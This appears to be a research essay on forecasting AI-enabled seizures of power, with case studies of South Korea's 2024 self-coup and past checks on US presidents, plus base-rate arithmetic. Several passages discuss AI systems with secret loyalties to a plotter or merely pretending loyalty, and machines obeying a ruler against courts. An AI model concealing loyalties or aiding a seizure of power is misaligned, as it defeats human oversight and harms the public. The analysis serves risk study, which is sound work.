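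AI might greatly speed up the thinking behind a plot, but probably not the building. A plotter would still need land, electricity, chips, raw materials and working robots, and most of these leave traces that officials can see. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would probably be too large to hide from rival states, yet they also expect governments to run such a project in haste and without public input. Both could be true, since people may know that a project exists without knowing what its systems can do. There is no evidence yet of AI speeding up a plot from beginning to end, so this difference from past coups is still conjecture.

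Laws can also delay a seizure of power, for example by requiring a waiting period before an army changes the instructions of its autonomous systems. This would work against a president who wants to appear lawful, but not against someone who has already taken control of the systems.

### Company executives

If company executives could attempt a coup, a forecast would have to include them alongside presidents and military officers. The total risk of a successful seizure is roughly the sum of the risks from the three groups, as long as each is small. The historical record is little help in estimating the risk from executives, because they have never had the means to seize power in a rich country.

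An executive would need physical force, which he could get through hidden loyalties, by hacking military systems or by having his company build it. In another of Forethought's scenarios, a company replaces its staff with AI, raises trillions of dollars and fills factories with general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break up the company, its chief executive switches the factories to making weapons. No AI company has armed forces today, and this scenario requires every other feature to be in place first.

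Executives also lack a president's legal claim to other people's obedience. Soldiers may hesitate when a president gives a doubtful order, but they have no reason to obey a chief executive. A government can investigate his company, cut off its contracts or arrest him. Forethought says companies should train their AI to refuse to help executives escape the oversight of boards and shareholders.

The same executives could also obstruct a president. A company that supplies a government's AI can write limits on its use into the contract and build some of them into the system. Whether powerful AI companies raise the total risk therefore depends partly on whether their leaders ally with heads of state or compete with them.

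### Ruling without supporters

A ruler whose machines fight, govern and produce could dismiss even the allies who helped him win. This would change how long his rule lasts, which the hazard of breakdown does not measure. If a dictatorship has a constant chance r of ending each year, it lasts 1/r years on average. At 5 percent a year that is 20 years, and at 0.5 percent it is 200. A seizure that is half as likely but leads to rule ten times as long therefore produces five times as many expected years of dictatorship. Nord and colleagues found that countries have reversed most recent episodes of democratic decline, but a forecaster could not count on the same after an AI-enabled seizure.

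Forethought goes further and suggests that such a ruler could have AI pursue his goals indefinitely, and that a ruler of the country with the most advanced AI could gain control over the rest of the world. This is the most speculative of the six features. It assumes that machines can do nearly all the work a country needs and that they stay loyal for decades. Filan's doubt about secret loyalties applies here too, since the machines might only be pretending to be loyal.

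The prospect of permanent rule could make some people more willing to try to seize power, but it could also make human helpers harder to find while plotters still need them. Allies stayed loyal to past dictators partly because the dictators continued to need them, and an ally who expects machines to replace him has less reason to take part.

### South Korea, December 2024

South Korea's president attempted a self-coup in late 2024. Diritti Comparati's *Failed Self-Coup Attempt in South Korea* describes the country as a stable and consolidated democracy that had changed governments peacefully four times since 1987. Its income per person was well above the $26,000 at which Hungary set Treisman's record for the richest democracy to break down, so a successful attempt would have broken that record. Because it failed, the attempt will be missing from datasets of breakdowns, as will Bolsonaro's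 in Brazil, but it is still evidence that leaders of rich democracies sometimes attempt self-coups.

President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television at 10:28 p.m. on 3 December. According to I-CONnect, a blog on constitutional law, about 1,900 police officers closed off the National Assembly, and some lawmakers climbed over its walls. More than 200 soldiers arrived around midnight. Thousands of citizens had gathered, and they helped lawmakers get in, according to IACL-AIDC Blog's *2024 Martial Law in South Korea* (2024). Shortly after 1 a.m., 190 of the 300 members, including 18 from Yoon's party, voted unanimously to lift martial law. The Cabinet lifted it about six hours after the declaration.

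Some people refused outright. Yoon telephoned Hong Jang-won, deputy chief of the intelligence service, and ordered him to help arrest people, but Hong did not. Lieutenant Colonel Kim Hyung-ki had orders to drag out lawmakers and disperse the crowd. I-CONnect's *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* describes his response as passive and notes that the soldiers did not fire at citizens. Others obeyed. Star Tribune's *South Korea's Constitutional Court removes police chief over martial law involvement* (2025) reports that the court later removed the national police chief, Cho Ji-ho, for sending officers to block lawmakers. The justice minister, Park Sung-jae, had the official who handles bans on leaving the country called in, and asked how many people the prisons could hold.

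Officers who say they deliberately acted slowly had a strong reason to claim this once the attempt had failed. The force was also small and arrived late, so poor planning may explain the failure as much as reluctance. But South Korea's own history favours reluctance as the explanation. In 1952 the Assembly also voted to lift martial law, and the president ignored the vote. I-CONnect's *Testing Democratic Resilience* argues that the difference in 2024 was how citizens, soldiers, police and officials responded to the vote.

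The courts have since punished the attempt severely. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office by eight votes to none in April 2025, and in February 2026 a trial court sentenced him to life in prison for leading an insurrection. That conviction isn't final. UA.News' *Former South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol appeals life sentence* reports that the appeals court will rule on 26 January 2027. The Supreme Court has upheld a separate seven-year sentence, mainly for resisting arrest and bypassing Cabinet members. In October 2026, The Korea Times' *Appeals court slashes ex-justice minister's sentence to 9 years* (2026) reported that judges had cut former justice minister Park's sentence from 25 years but still found that he played a key role.

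Automation would have affected the obstacles Yoon met very unevenly.

| Obstacle | What happened | What automation would change |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers and police | Many carried out orders half-heartedly | Machines loyal to Yoon would have removed it |
| Intelligence service | Its deputy chief did not help with arrests | Software could have found people, but someone would still have had to detain them |
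| Crowds | Thousands came to the Assembly | Machines would have been harder to shame or persuade |
| Lawmakers | Enough of them got in to hold a vote | Machines could have sealed the building, but ignoring a vote would still have been illegal |
| Cabinet | The law required ministers to deliberate | Nothing |
| Constitutional Court | It removed Yoon four months later | The court could still rule, but officials' machines might not obey it |
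| Markets and allies | Shares plunged and diplomacy stalled | Little |

Robots instructed to follow the law would have struggled to judge whether South Korea's declaration of martial law was legal. The constitution lets a president declare martial law, and the Constitutional Court took four months to find this declaration unlawful. A robot might have treated it as valid for a few hours, which was all the president needed. The order to block lawmakers was easier to judge, because the constitution doesn't allow martial law to restrict the Assembly. Designers could train robots to recognize clear violations like this one, even if they leave harder questions to the courts.

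Yoon's bodyguards show what a more loyal force can do. In January 2025, the Presidential Security Service used barricades to stop investigators from arresting him. The Straits Times' *Top court upholds South Korean ex-president Yoon's 7-year jail sentence* also mentions barbed wire and drills in forming human chains. When investigators returned in greater numbers about two weeks later, most of the guards did not resist, and Yoon was taken into custody that day. Machines would not have become afraid to resist in the meantime.

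The case also involved a little military automation. Courts found that Yoon had ordered drone flights into North Korea to provoke a reaction that would justify martial law, and in December 2026 an appeals court cut his sentence for the flights from 30 years to 23, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026). His lawyers called the flights a response to balloons carrying rubbish from the North. The drones had no pilots on board, but the operation still needed a chain of people to carry it out, and the courts also sentenced his defence minister and a military intelligence chief. Today's unmanned weapons do much more to keep soldiers out of danger than to remove them from the chain of command.

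### What stays comparable

Yoon's motives were similar to those of earlier plotters. He was in conflict with an opposition-controlled legislature and claimed to be rooting out "anti-state forces". Presidents will continue to have such conflicts whether or not their armies use AI, so past cases remain useful for judging how often a deadlock leads someone to attempt to seize power. They are less useful for company executives, whose conflicts with governments have usually been about money and regulation.

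Plotters will still want legal cover. Yoon called 11 Cabinet members to his office before his martial law broadcast, although several testified that he informed them of his decision instead of asking for their views. He then falsified the official proclamation to hide the lapse and later destroyed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026). His prime minister, Han Duck-soo, is serving 15 years because judges found that he helped give the declaration procedural legitimacy, according to The Korea Times' *Appeals court cuts ex-PM's sentence to 15 years, but upholds insurrection conviction* (2026). Legal cover persuades people to obey, and AI systems trained to follow the law would require it too. Forethought worries that a leader's own AI could write arguments good enough to satisfy those systems.

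AI does not remove rival elites either. The 18 members of Yoon's party who voted against him had careers to protect. Generals and senior officials would also resist an automated state because they would lose their influence in it. Other AI companies would also be rivals, unless one company had pulled far ahead.

Foreign governments and investors would still react. A country that imports its chips and sells most of what it makes abroad could not easily withstand sanctions, even with a robot army. But the country with the most advanced AI may be strong enough to ignore outsiders. Katzke and Futerman argue, however, that if other states believed its AI would soon give it a decisive military advantage, they might attack before that happened. The foreign response could then be far more violent than it was to most past coups.

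People will also keep filling key posts for a long time. Forethought itself doesn't expect full automation to happen overnight. Yoon's attempt relied on many administrative tasks, such as managing exit bans and finding room in prisons. A plotter with robot soldiers would still need many people to cooperate if people did all the other work. Past success rates remain relevant to the parts of a plan that people carry out. The need for cooperation is a weaker safeguard if a small automated force is enough to make everyone else stand aside, as a few battalions sometimes were in past coups.

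Finally, defenders will have AI too. South Korean lawmakers learned of the martial-law declaration from television and their phones, and the opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, streamed his journey to the Assembly live and asked citizens to come. The army's first decree put the media under its control, but this did not stop the lawmakers. AI tools could help a legislature spot unusual orders, check a president's legal claims within minutes and protect its communications. Forethought recommends giving trusted people in the legislature, including members of more than one party, the same level of AI access as the head of state, and using AI to find and repair weaknesses in military systems before the armed forces come to depend on autonomous weapons. Both measures have to be in place before an attempt, because the South Korean lawmakers had less than three hours.

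## Whether past checks on presidents show that the United States would resist an AI-enabled seizure

People who trust American democracy often cite the country's own history rather than statistics from other countries. *Trump and the Crisis of Liberal Democracy*, an article from Donald Trump's first term, notes that optimists point to the Civil War, the Palmer Raids, McCarthyism and Watergate, because the political system recovered from each. Others add Franklin Roosevelt's plan to enlarge the Supreme Court, Harry Truman's seizure of the steel mills and Trump's attempt to overturn the 2020 election. Unlike a hazard rate, cases like these can show who stopped a president and what they had to do. A forecaster can then ask whether the same check would work if AI systems did those people's jobs.

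### Five presidents

| President | What he tried | Who stopped him, and how | Time it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lincoln, 1861 | Holding prisoners without review by a judge | Nobody during the war; the Supreme Court ruled against his military trials afterwards | Five years |
| Roosevelt, 1937 | Adding up to six justices to the Supreme Court | The Senate, which shelved his bill | Five and a half months |
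| Truman, 1952 | Taking over the steel mills without a law | The Supreme Court, by a ruling he obeyed | 55 days |
| Nixon, 1972 | Covering up his campaign's crimes | Prosecutors, judges and Congress, until he resigned | 26 months |
| Trump, 2020 | Staying in office after losing an election | State officials, judges, Justice Department lawyers and his vice president | 65 days |

The list of past checks on presidents includes Lincoln, although nobody stopped him from suspending habeas corpus, a prisoner's right to have a judge decide whether the detention is lawful. Early in the Civil War, he let the army suspend it between Washington and Philadelphia, and soldiers arrested John Merryman, a Maryland militia officer. The general in charge refused to bring Merryman to court, and when Chief Justice Roger Taney sent a marshal to Fort McHenry, the guards wouldn't let him in. Taney ruled that only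 Congress could suspend the right. Congress gave Lincoln that power in 1863. The Supreme Court didn't rule against his military trials of civilians until 1866, after the war and his death. Lincoln did hold the 1864 election, which he had expected that summer to lose.

After the Supreme Court struck down several of his economic laws, Roosevelt asked Congress to let him appoint an extra justice for each one who stayed on past seventy. The plan was legal, because the Constitution doesn't fix the number of justices. Roosevelt's fellow Democrats held more than three-quarters of the Senate, but some of them led the opposition, and the Senate voted 70 to 20 to send the bill back to committee. By then the Court had begun to uphold his laws, so he got much of what he wanted even though the bill failed.

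Truman took over the steel mills to prevent a strike from cutting off supply during the Korean War. The owners sued, and in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he had no power to do this without Congress. Truman disagreed but gave the mills back the same day. The workers then went on strike for 53 days.

Watergate took much longer. In June 1972, men working for Richard Nixon's re-election campaign broke into the Democratic Party's offices, and Nixon helped hide the connection. A year later, a Senate committee learned that Nixon recorded his own conversations. When the special prosecutor demanded the tapes, Nixon had him fired, but the next prosecutor took the demand to the Supreme Court and won unanimously. One tape showed Nixon approving a plan to have the CIA obstruct the FBI's investigation. His support among Republicans collapsed, and he resigned 16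 days after the ruling.

After losing in 2020, Trump pressed officials to change or delay the result. He asked Georgia's secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, to "find" 11,780 votes, one more than Joe Biden's lead. When he considered making an ally acting attorney general, senior Justice Department officials threatened to resign together. Mike Pence, who presided over the count in Congress, refused to reject any state's votes. A mob then overran the Capitol. According to Lieberman and Mettler, it came within feet of capturing Pence. Congress confirmed Biden's victory early the next morning.

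### Offices and the people who hold them

The Senate blocked Roosevelt's court-packing plan in 1937, and the Supreme Court ended Truman's seizure of the steel mills in 1952. Neither check required anyone in the executive branch to disobey the president. Truman's commerce secretary ran the mills until the Court ruled against the seizure. Both presidents could have lost in the same way even if AI systems had staffed every federal department, as long as the presidents accepted the result.

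The check on Nixon during Watergate depended both on institutions and on officials who refused to go along with the White House. In 1972 the White House gave Johnnie Walters, the head of the tax service, a list of several hundred political opponents to investigate, and he locked it in a safe. In October 1973 the attorney general and his deputy refused to dismiss the special prosecutor, but the next official in line, Robert Bork, did it. The two refusals still alarmed the public and Congress, and within two weeks Nixon had promised to surrender tapes and accepted a new prosecutor.

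Bork's compliance shows a limit of refusal as a safeguard. If each official in line independently has a 70 percent chance of refusing, the chance that five in a row refuse is about 17 percent, so a president who needs only one of them to sign will usually succeed. Refusal is a better safeguard against plans that need many people at once, but machines could make those plans easier to carry out.

The people who refused to help overturn the 2020 election mostly held offices with legal powers of their own. Raffensperger could refuse to change Georgia's count because state law, not the president, gave him his job. But holding such an office didn't guarantee that someone would refuse. On Michigan's canvassing board, which certifies the state's results, one Republican abstained and the other, Aaron Van Langevelde, voted to certify. State law required a vote from each party, so without his vote the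 state would have had to go to court. In Congress, 147 Republicans voted to reject at least one state's results.

How much AI would change these outcomes depends on the job. A tax service could let software choose whom to audit, and the software would follow a list of the president's opponents unless its designers had prevented it. A loyal commissioner would then have no auditors who might leak the list. In Raffensperger's case, machines had already counted Georgia's ballots and officials had checked the count by hand. Trump needed a person with legal authority to announce a different total, and better software wouldn't have given him one.

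Watergate also shows that machine records can help investigators. Nixon's recording system taped his conversations automatically, and the tapes convinced his own party that he was guilty. An AI system that logged every order could provide even better evidence, but only if the president could not erase the log and a court could obtain it.

### The cases that optimists leave out

No institution stopped Roosevelt from interning Japanese Americans during the Second World War. In February 1942, he authorized the army to remove people from the West Coast, and it sent about 120,000 people of Japanese descent to camps, about two-thirds of them American citizens. Attorney General Francis Biddle objected and then gave way. The Census Bureau helped the army by tabulating where Japanese Americans lived. The Supreme Court upheld the policy in December 1944, and the last camp closed in 1946. In 1988, Congress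 apologized and approved payments to the survivors.

Checks had more mixed results during the two Red Scares. In the Palmer Raids of 1919 and 1920, federal agents arrested thousands of suspected radicals, often without warrants, to deport the foreigners among them. Louis Post, an acting secretary of labor, reviewed the cases and cancelled more than a thousand deportation warrants. Members of Congress tried to impeach him for it. Truman's own programme was part of the purge of suspected communists after 1947, and Congress drove much of the rest. The Supreme Court upheld the jailing of Communist Party leaders in 1951. The Senate censured Joseph McCarthy, the purge's best-known champion, in December 1954, nearly five years after his first accusations.

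Authoritarian rule in the South lasted longest. From 1890 southern states used literacy tests, poll taxes and new constitutions to stop black men from voting. In Louisiana the number of registered black voters fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 1,300 in 1904. Lieberman and Mettler estimate that the damage to democracy lasted about sixty years. In 1903 the Supreme Court declined to help black citizens whom Alabama had kept off its voter rolls, and Congress didn't pass an effective remedy until 1965. White supremacists also carried out a successful armed coup in Wilmington, North Carolina, in November 1898. They forced the elected city government to resign, killed an unknown number of black residents and took office themselves, and President McKinley did nothing.

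These cases aren't fully comparable to the other five, because presidents weren't responsible for all of them. But they still show that the checks protected people who had power. Truman took property from steel companies, Roosevelt threatened the Supreme Court, and Nixon and Trump cheated a rival party. All the intended victims had lawyers, votes or seats in Congress. Japanese Americans, foreign radicals and black southerners had far less power, and large parts of the white public approved of what happened to them. This partly supports the sceptics, since anyone who seized the whole American state would threaten powerful people from the start. But a careful plotter could begin with people whom few would defend, and use the campaign against them to build the means for a wider seizure.

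Favoring cases in which a president was stopped makes the checks look stronger than they are. Suppose that presidents overreach a hundred times and others stop them fifty times. Suppose also that 80 percent of the stopped attempts become famous crises, because someone fought the president and won, but only 20 percent of the successful attempts do, because the public comes to see them as ordinary policy. A historian who collects famous crises will find forty stopped attempts and ten successful ones, and will conclude that the checks work 80 percent of the time instead of 50.

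The estimate from the American list also depends on which cases are counted. If all five presidents count as stopped, the rule of succession gives a 6 in 7 chance, or 86 percent, that the next one will be. Counting Lincoln as unstopped and adding internment, the two Red Scares and Jim Crow leaves four of nine stopped, and the chance drops to 5 in 11, or 45 percent. Neither figure is a serious estimate, because all nine cases were picked by hand. Presidents have presumably also dropped many plans because they expected to lose, and leaving those out biases the figures downward.

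The country recovered even from its worst cases, as optimists can point out, but recovery is a lower standard than resistance. In the Palmer Raids and McCarthyism, both on the optimists' list, the government had already jailed, dismissed or deported people by the time anyone stopped it. Recovery also required that the people in charge could later lose power, which an AI-enabled seizure might prevent.

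### The second Trump administration in court

HeadTopics' *Trump administration uses legal jujitsu to outmaneuver courts and win policy goals* reports that judges have ruled against the Trump administration at an unprecedented rate since January 2025. The Supreme Court struck down Trump's sweeping tariffs, but the administration has also won important cases. In June 2025 the Court barred district judges from issuing nationwide injunctions, which had let a single judge halt a policy across the country. It has also sided with the administration in a series of emergency appeals.

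Losing in court has not always stopped Trump's policies. After the tariff ruling, he used other laws to impose new duties on about 60 countries. His administration demolished the East Wing of the White House in three days in October 2025 to build a ballroom, and crews worked 20 hours a day while the lawsuits continued. The government's lawyer told the Supreme Court that the project was 65 percent complete by August 2026. The suit failed on a technicality, although Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the project was probably unlawful.

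The administration has also broken direct court orders, most often in immigration cases. The Daily Beast's *Trump Judge Condemns ICE Over ‘Unimaginable’ Failures* reports that one judge in Minnesota documented 210 violations in 143 cases. Jason Pulliam, a judge in Texas whom Trump appointed, found that officials had deported a man despite his order, but he accepted that they hadn't meant to defy him and didn't hold them in contempt. Another judge held the government in contempt after finding that it had violated three of her orders by deporting a young Salvadoran for the second time, according to Talking Points Memo's *Judge Finds Trump Admin in Contempt of Court Again for Wrongful Deportation*. She ordered the government to bring him back, but her order mentioned no penalty.

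Such violations differ from Lincoln's open refusal in 1861. The White House says it obeys court orders, and when judges catch a violation, the government usually blames a mistake. In October 2026, advertisements promoting Trump at public expense ran nearly 400 times after a judge had banned them. Common Dreams' *Trump DOJ Apologizes After Taxpayer-Funded Propaganda Ads Defy Judge's Order to Stop* reports that the Justice Department apologized, blaming an email its lawyers hadn't seen, and the government then told its contractor to stop. An official who feels he needs an excuse still accepts that the order binds him. But excuses are easy to make if nobody is punished, and they can cover deliberate delay.

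Judges have become less trusting as a result. American courts normally presume that officials have acted properly unless someone shows otherwise, which lawyers call the presumption of regularity. *The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation (5th edition)* (Goodman, Watt and Morganstein-Foley, 2026) documents the conduct that has led courts to stop giving the administration that presumption.

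### The elections of November 2026

The same distrust helped decide the year's most important cases, which were about the midterm elections. In mid-October the Justice Department sued to make California set aside the ballots of more than 20,000 voters it suspected of not being citizens. Los Angeles County officials checked 200 names from the list and found that nearly 40 percent seemed to belong to people born in the United States, according to Outlook India's *US Supreme Court Rejects Trump Bid To Block California Ballots*. A district judge and an appeals court refused the request. On 2 November, the day before the election, the Supreme Court refused it too, with no public dissents.

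Judges ruled on several related cases that day. KTVU's *Supreme Court rejects Trump administration push* reports that one judge held that the government had probably violated the clause of the Constitution that leaves election rules to the states and Congress. Talking Points Memo's *Trump Waylaid by Amazing Series of Court Setbacks on Election Eve* (2026), which is openly hostile to Trump, adds that another judge barred federal agencies from sending out more lists of suspected noncitizens. An appeals panel sided with the administration, but the full court threw out that ruling within hours.

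State officials also refused federal demands. Deidre Henderson, Utah's Republican lieutenant governor, would not give the Justice Department voters' personal information because she believed the law forbade it. The department sued her, investigated her and threatened to prosecute her, but a federal judge sided with her, according to FOX 13 News' *Utah's Board of Canvassers certifies the 2026 midterm elections* (2026). The department had also sued more than twenty other states, without success, as KSL's *Utah board votes unanimously to certify the midterm election results* reports. Henderson's case combines both kinds of check, because she refused as an individual, but state law gave her control of the records and a court protected her refusal.

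Democrats then won both houses of Congress. By 7 November they had 254 House seats to the Republicans' 162, and 54 Senate seats to 44, with the rest undecided, according to Yeni Şafak's *Democrats expand House control as more midterm races called*. CBS News' *2026 midterm election live updates as Democrats prepare to take Congress* (2026) reports that Republican-led states had redrawn congressional districts to prevent a Democratic win, and that the party was on course to lose every seat it had tried to gain that way. Michigan's canvassing board, with two members from each party, certified the results unanimously. Trump told the New York Times that he was "absolutely willing" to accept them, although News From The States' *Election denialism losing steam as Trump flip flops on accepting midterm results* (2026) describes him as wavering a week later. The Justice Department dropped its California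 suit.

The size of the victory makes the election a weak test of the checks. Talking Points Memo's *‘Too Big To Rig,’ but for Real This Time* argues that the margin left Trump nothing to contest, and reports that Republican senators had been planning not to seat the Democratic candidate in Alaska if she won. If Trump was 90 percent likely to accept a landslide under strong checks and 80 percent likely under weak ones, his acceptance should move someone who started at even odds to only about 53 percent confidence that the checks are strong. The rulings on the day before the election are better evidence, because the judges made them without knowing who would win.

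### Containment and breakdown

Scholars who expect containment can point to a successful forecast. In mid-2025 Kaufman, in *Democratic Resilience in the United States*, predicted that courts and states would leave room for opposition and that Democrats had a good chance of retaking the House. He argued that judges learn their standards in law schools, clerkships and bar associations that no president controls, and that even Trump's own appointees had ruled against him. The California ballot cases fit that account, although a Trump appointee cast the dissenting vote in the appeals court.

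Kaufman is less confident about courts in general. He cites a study by Vanessa Boese and colleagues that found independent courts restrain governments that weaken democracy. But Aurel Croissant and Lars Lott find that courts help prevent democratic decline and make no difference once it is under way. Other work he cites links weak legislatures to a greater danger of decline. The Republican Congress of 2025 and 2026 mostly let Trump expand his powers, so the new Congress will change the condition that worried Kaufman most.

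Those who fear breakdown argue that the old cases happened under easier conditions. Lieberman and Mettler find only one of their four threats, the growth of presidential power, in the 1930s and 1970s, but all four today. Polarization was low then, so Democrats could defeat Roosevelt's bill and Republicans could abandon Nixon. Lieberman and Mettler also report that most of the Republican members of Congress who backed Trump's impeachment after the Capitol attack lost their seats. A check that relies on the president's own party is weaker when its members expect to lose their seats for opposing him.

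Bright Line Watch's *Violence, redistricting, and democratic norms in Trump's America* (2025) reports that 703 political scientists rated American democracy at 54 out of 100 on average in September 2025, down from 67 in November 2024. They gave 92 to a hypothetical strong democracy and 44 to a hypothetical illiberal one, where elections are not fully competitive and courts seldom overturn the government's actions. Neither feature of the illiberal democracy fits the United States of November 2026, when courts blocked the government repeatedly and the opposition won. Like the survey, V-Dem's downgrade was based on conditions in 2025, before the midterms.

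Both camps are partly right. Elections, courts and state governments held, but the checks inside the federal government have weakened. Kaufman writes that purges of the civil service and the appointment of loyalists have removed or damaged them. In November 2024, 68 percent of the political scientists thought the country fully or mostly avoided using government agencies to punish opponents. By September 2025, only 7 percent did. Trump achieved this with human appointees and didn't need AI to get past officials like Walters and Richardson.

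### Machines in the same jobs

For forecasting an AI-enabled seizure, this split matters more than the number of cases on either side. Refusal inside the executive branch is already the weakest check, and obedient AI systems would remove it by replacing the officials who might refuse. Courts, Congress and state officials would keep their legal powers. To make his actions look lawful, a president would still need a judge's ruling or a state's certificate, which AI can't issue.

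Those powers matter only if someone carries out the decisions. The Supreme Court has no army, and the marshals who enforce its orders work for the Justice Department. Truman and Nixon obeyed the courts anyway. In Merryman's case, the oldest on the list, Lincoln ignored the Chief Justice and his soldiers sided with him, which makes it the closest to what Forethought fears. Those soldiers had their own opinions about the war and might have refused a less popular order, but machines instructed to obey the president would not refuse.

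Another difficulty is that checks take time. The fastest on the list took 55 days, and even the California case took more than two weeks. Judges can move faster, as they did on the day before the election, but only when they know what is about to happen. The ballroom shows how much a president can finish while a case is pending. Changing the instructions of an army's AI systems might take hours, with no visible work for a neighbour to photograph and no broadcast like the one that alerted South Korea's lawmakers.

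AI could also have improved the government's case in California. The government's list failed partly because it was full of errors that county officials could find by checking 200 names. A more capable system might have produced a cleaner list, or a misleading one that was harder to discredit. But the constitutional objection would have remained, and California could itself have used AI to check all 20,000 names in a day.

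None of the cases involves a company that tried to take over the government. In 1952 the steel companies sued after Truman seized their mills. A president who seized an AI company's systems by decree would face the same precedent. He would probably look first for a law that authorized the seizure, since Truman lost largely because he lacked one.

The American cases are good evidence that a president who openly tries to cancel an election would meet organized resistance, and that the resistance would probably win while he still depends on people to carry out his orders, but they are poor evidence about a president who no longer needs those people. The most useful precedent for that case is the Senate of 1937, which blocked Roosevelt's plan to expand the Supreme Court before he had appointed any extra justices. The Congress that meets in January 2027 could likewise act early on military AI.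 A law specifying which orders the armed forces' machines must refuse would need Trump's signature or two-thirds of both houses, and Democrats have neither. But the House can refuse, without his signature, to fund systems whose instructions it hasn't seen.

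## How far the historical record can be repaired

Some of the checks that stopped past American presidents depended on people whose jobs AI might take over, so a forecaster can't assume that past frequencies will continue. But parts of the record may still apply, and if she can identify them, she can rely on them and use her own judgement only for the rest.

### Splitting the hazard

If a forecaster expects leaders to want more power as often as before and AI to make it easier to take, she can keep the historical attempt rate, adjust only the success rate, and multiply the two to get the hazard.

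In a hypothetical country, someone attempts to seize power in 1 percent of years, and one attempt in ten succeeds. The risk of a successful seizure is therefore 0.1 percent a year, or about 3 percent over thirty years. If AI raises the success rate to 50 percent, the risk rises to 0.5 percent a year, or about 14 percent over thirty years. If AI also doubles the number of attempts, the risk rises to 1 percent a year, or about 26 percent over thirty years.

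The two higher figures assume that powerful AI is available for the whole thirty years. If the forecaster gives that a 30 percent chance, and otherwise expects no such AI at all, raising the success rate to 50 percent gives

0.3 × 14% + 0.7 × 3% ≈ 6%.

Doubling the attempts as well gives about 10 percent. That matches Davidson's guess for the United States, but he reached it without a base rate, and other plausible inputs would give a very different answer. If the AI arrived only after fifteen years, the 6 percent would fall to about 5 percent.

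### Which inputs come from data

The attempt rate has the best support. In Asia Times, the political scientists John Joseph Chin and Joe Wright report 46 self-coup attempts by democratically elected leaders since 1945. If the world had about 60 democracies in an average year, that is roughly one attempt per 100 democracies per year. The figure depends on how a self-coup is defined. In *Power Grabs from the Top*, Goldsmith (2024) found large discrepancies between eight international datasets and verified 147 self-coups in all kinds of regime between 1950 and 2022.

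Estimates of the success rate differ much more. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) counts 457 attempted coups, of which 227 succeeded, meaning the plotters held power for at least a week. It excludes self-coups. Chin and Wright say more than four in five self-coup attempts by elected leaders succeed. *The Trump Self-Coup Attempt* (Pion-Berlin, Bruneau and Goetze, 2022) found that self-coups succeeded in 18 of 21 cases under dictatorships but only two of seven in presidential democracies.

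All of these rates are well above the 10 percent in the illustration, which reflects a judgement that a rich, old democracy is harder to seize than the countries where people have usually tried. That judgement also determines how much AI could raise the success rate, because a rate of 10 percent could rise tenfold but a rate of 80 percent could rise by only a quarter.

The table starts from the 6 percent estimate and changes one input at a time.

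| Input | Value used | Evidence from past cases | Thirty-year risk if the input changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt rate without AI | 1% a year | Counts of self-coups and coups | 1% if it is 0.2% a year, 12% if it is 2% |
| Success rate without AI | 10% | Rates from other kinds of country | 5% if it is 2%, 10% if it is 29% |
| Success rate with AI | 50% | None | 3% if it is 10%, 9% if it is 90% |
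| Effect of AI on attempts | None | None | 4% if attempts halve, 26% if they rise tenfold |
| Chance that the AI exists throughout | 30% | None | 3.5% if it is 5%, 13% if it is 90% |

In the original illustration, raising the success rate makes the largest difference, because it multiplies the hazard by five. Over the ranges in the table, AI's effect on attempts matters most, because attempts that are very rare today have a lot of room to increase, while the success rate can't go above 100 percent.

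### Why the two rates move together

Coup risk doesn't split cleanly into a rate of attempts and a rate of success, because AI could not change one and leave the other alone. In *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts*, part of a dissertation on irregular transfers of power, Zhu argues that nobody stages a coup without some assurance of success, because failed plotters risk prison, exile or death. About half of the 491 coups in Zhu's data succeeded. That is a high rate for something so dangerous, probably because people with poor odds rarely try.

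A made-up example shows how this can mislead a forecaster. Suppose leaders have 100 opportunities to seize power. The chance of success is 5 percent on 95 of them, 40 percent on four, and 80 percent on one. If leaders act only when the chance is at least 40 percent, they try five times and succeed 2.4 times on average, a success rate of 48 percent.

Now suppose AI adds 40 percentage points to the chance of success on every occasion, up to a maximum of 100 percent. Leaders act on all 100 occasions and succeed about 47 times. The hazard is about twenty times higher, but the success rate has barely changed, so anyone tracking only the success rate would miss AI's effect.

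Powell and Thyne's data loosely fit this pattern. Coup attempts peaked in the mid-1960s and then became less common, but the success rate did not fall with them. Of the 18 attempts from 2003 onwards, 12 succeeded. Regions differ in a similar way. Africa had 169 attempts and Europe had 12, but about half of the African attempts and a third of the European ones succeeded. Europe had fewer successful coups mainly because it had fewer attempts, although a success rate based on 12 attempts is very uncertain. A forecaster who adjusts only the success rate may be adjusting a factor that has varied less than the number of attempts.

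The line between a plot and an attempt causes a similar problem. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* at the University of Illinois lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies between 1945 and early 2026. The success rate is 54 percent if conspiracies are left out and 41 percent if they count as attempts. The number of successful coups is the same either way, so the choice affects the correction but not the historical hazard. Secretly loyal AI systems could help more plots reach the point of action, which would raise the attempt rate if conspiracies are left out and the success rate if they are counted.

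### Carrying a finding over to new conditions

Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim, another computer scientist, worked out when a causal finding from one setting applies in another. They call this transportability. In one of their examples, researchers run a medical trial in Los Angeles and want to know how well the treatment would work in New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment has the same effect on people of the same age in both cities, the researchers can keep the Los Angeles result for each age group and weight it by the ages of New Yorkers:

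P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P*(z).

P refers to Los Angeles and P* to New York, y is recovery, and z is an age group. The expression do(x) means that researchers assign the treatment instead of observing who takes it. To use the method, they must draw a diagram of what causes what and mark every point at which the cities differ. If the cities differ only in the ages of their residents, the formula works. If the treatment itself works differently in New York, even for people of the same age, researchers can't work out its effect there from the Los Angeles trial.

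For self-coups, support from the armed forces could play the role that age plays in the medical example. Pion-Berlin and his co-authors examined nine self-coups in countries that were at least minimally democratic. Four succeeded, all with military support. Of the five failures, only El Salvador's in 2020 had it. Leaders with military support therefore succeeded in four cases out of five, and leaders without it in none out of four. If this relationship stays the same when machines replace soldiers, then

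success rate ≈ 0.8 × P*(support).

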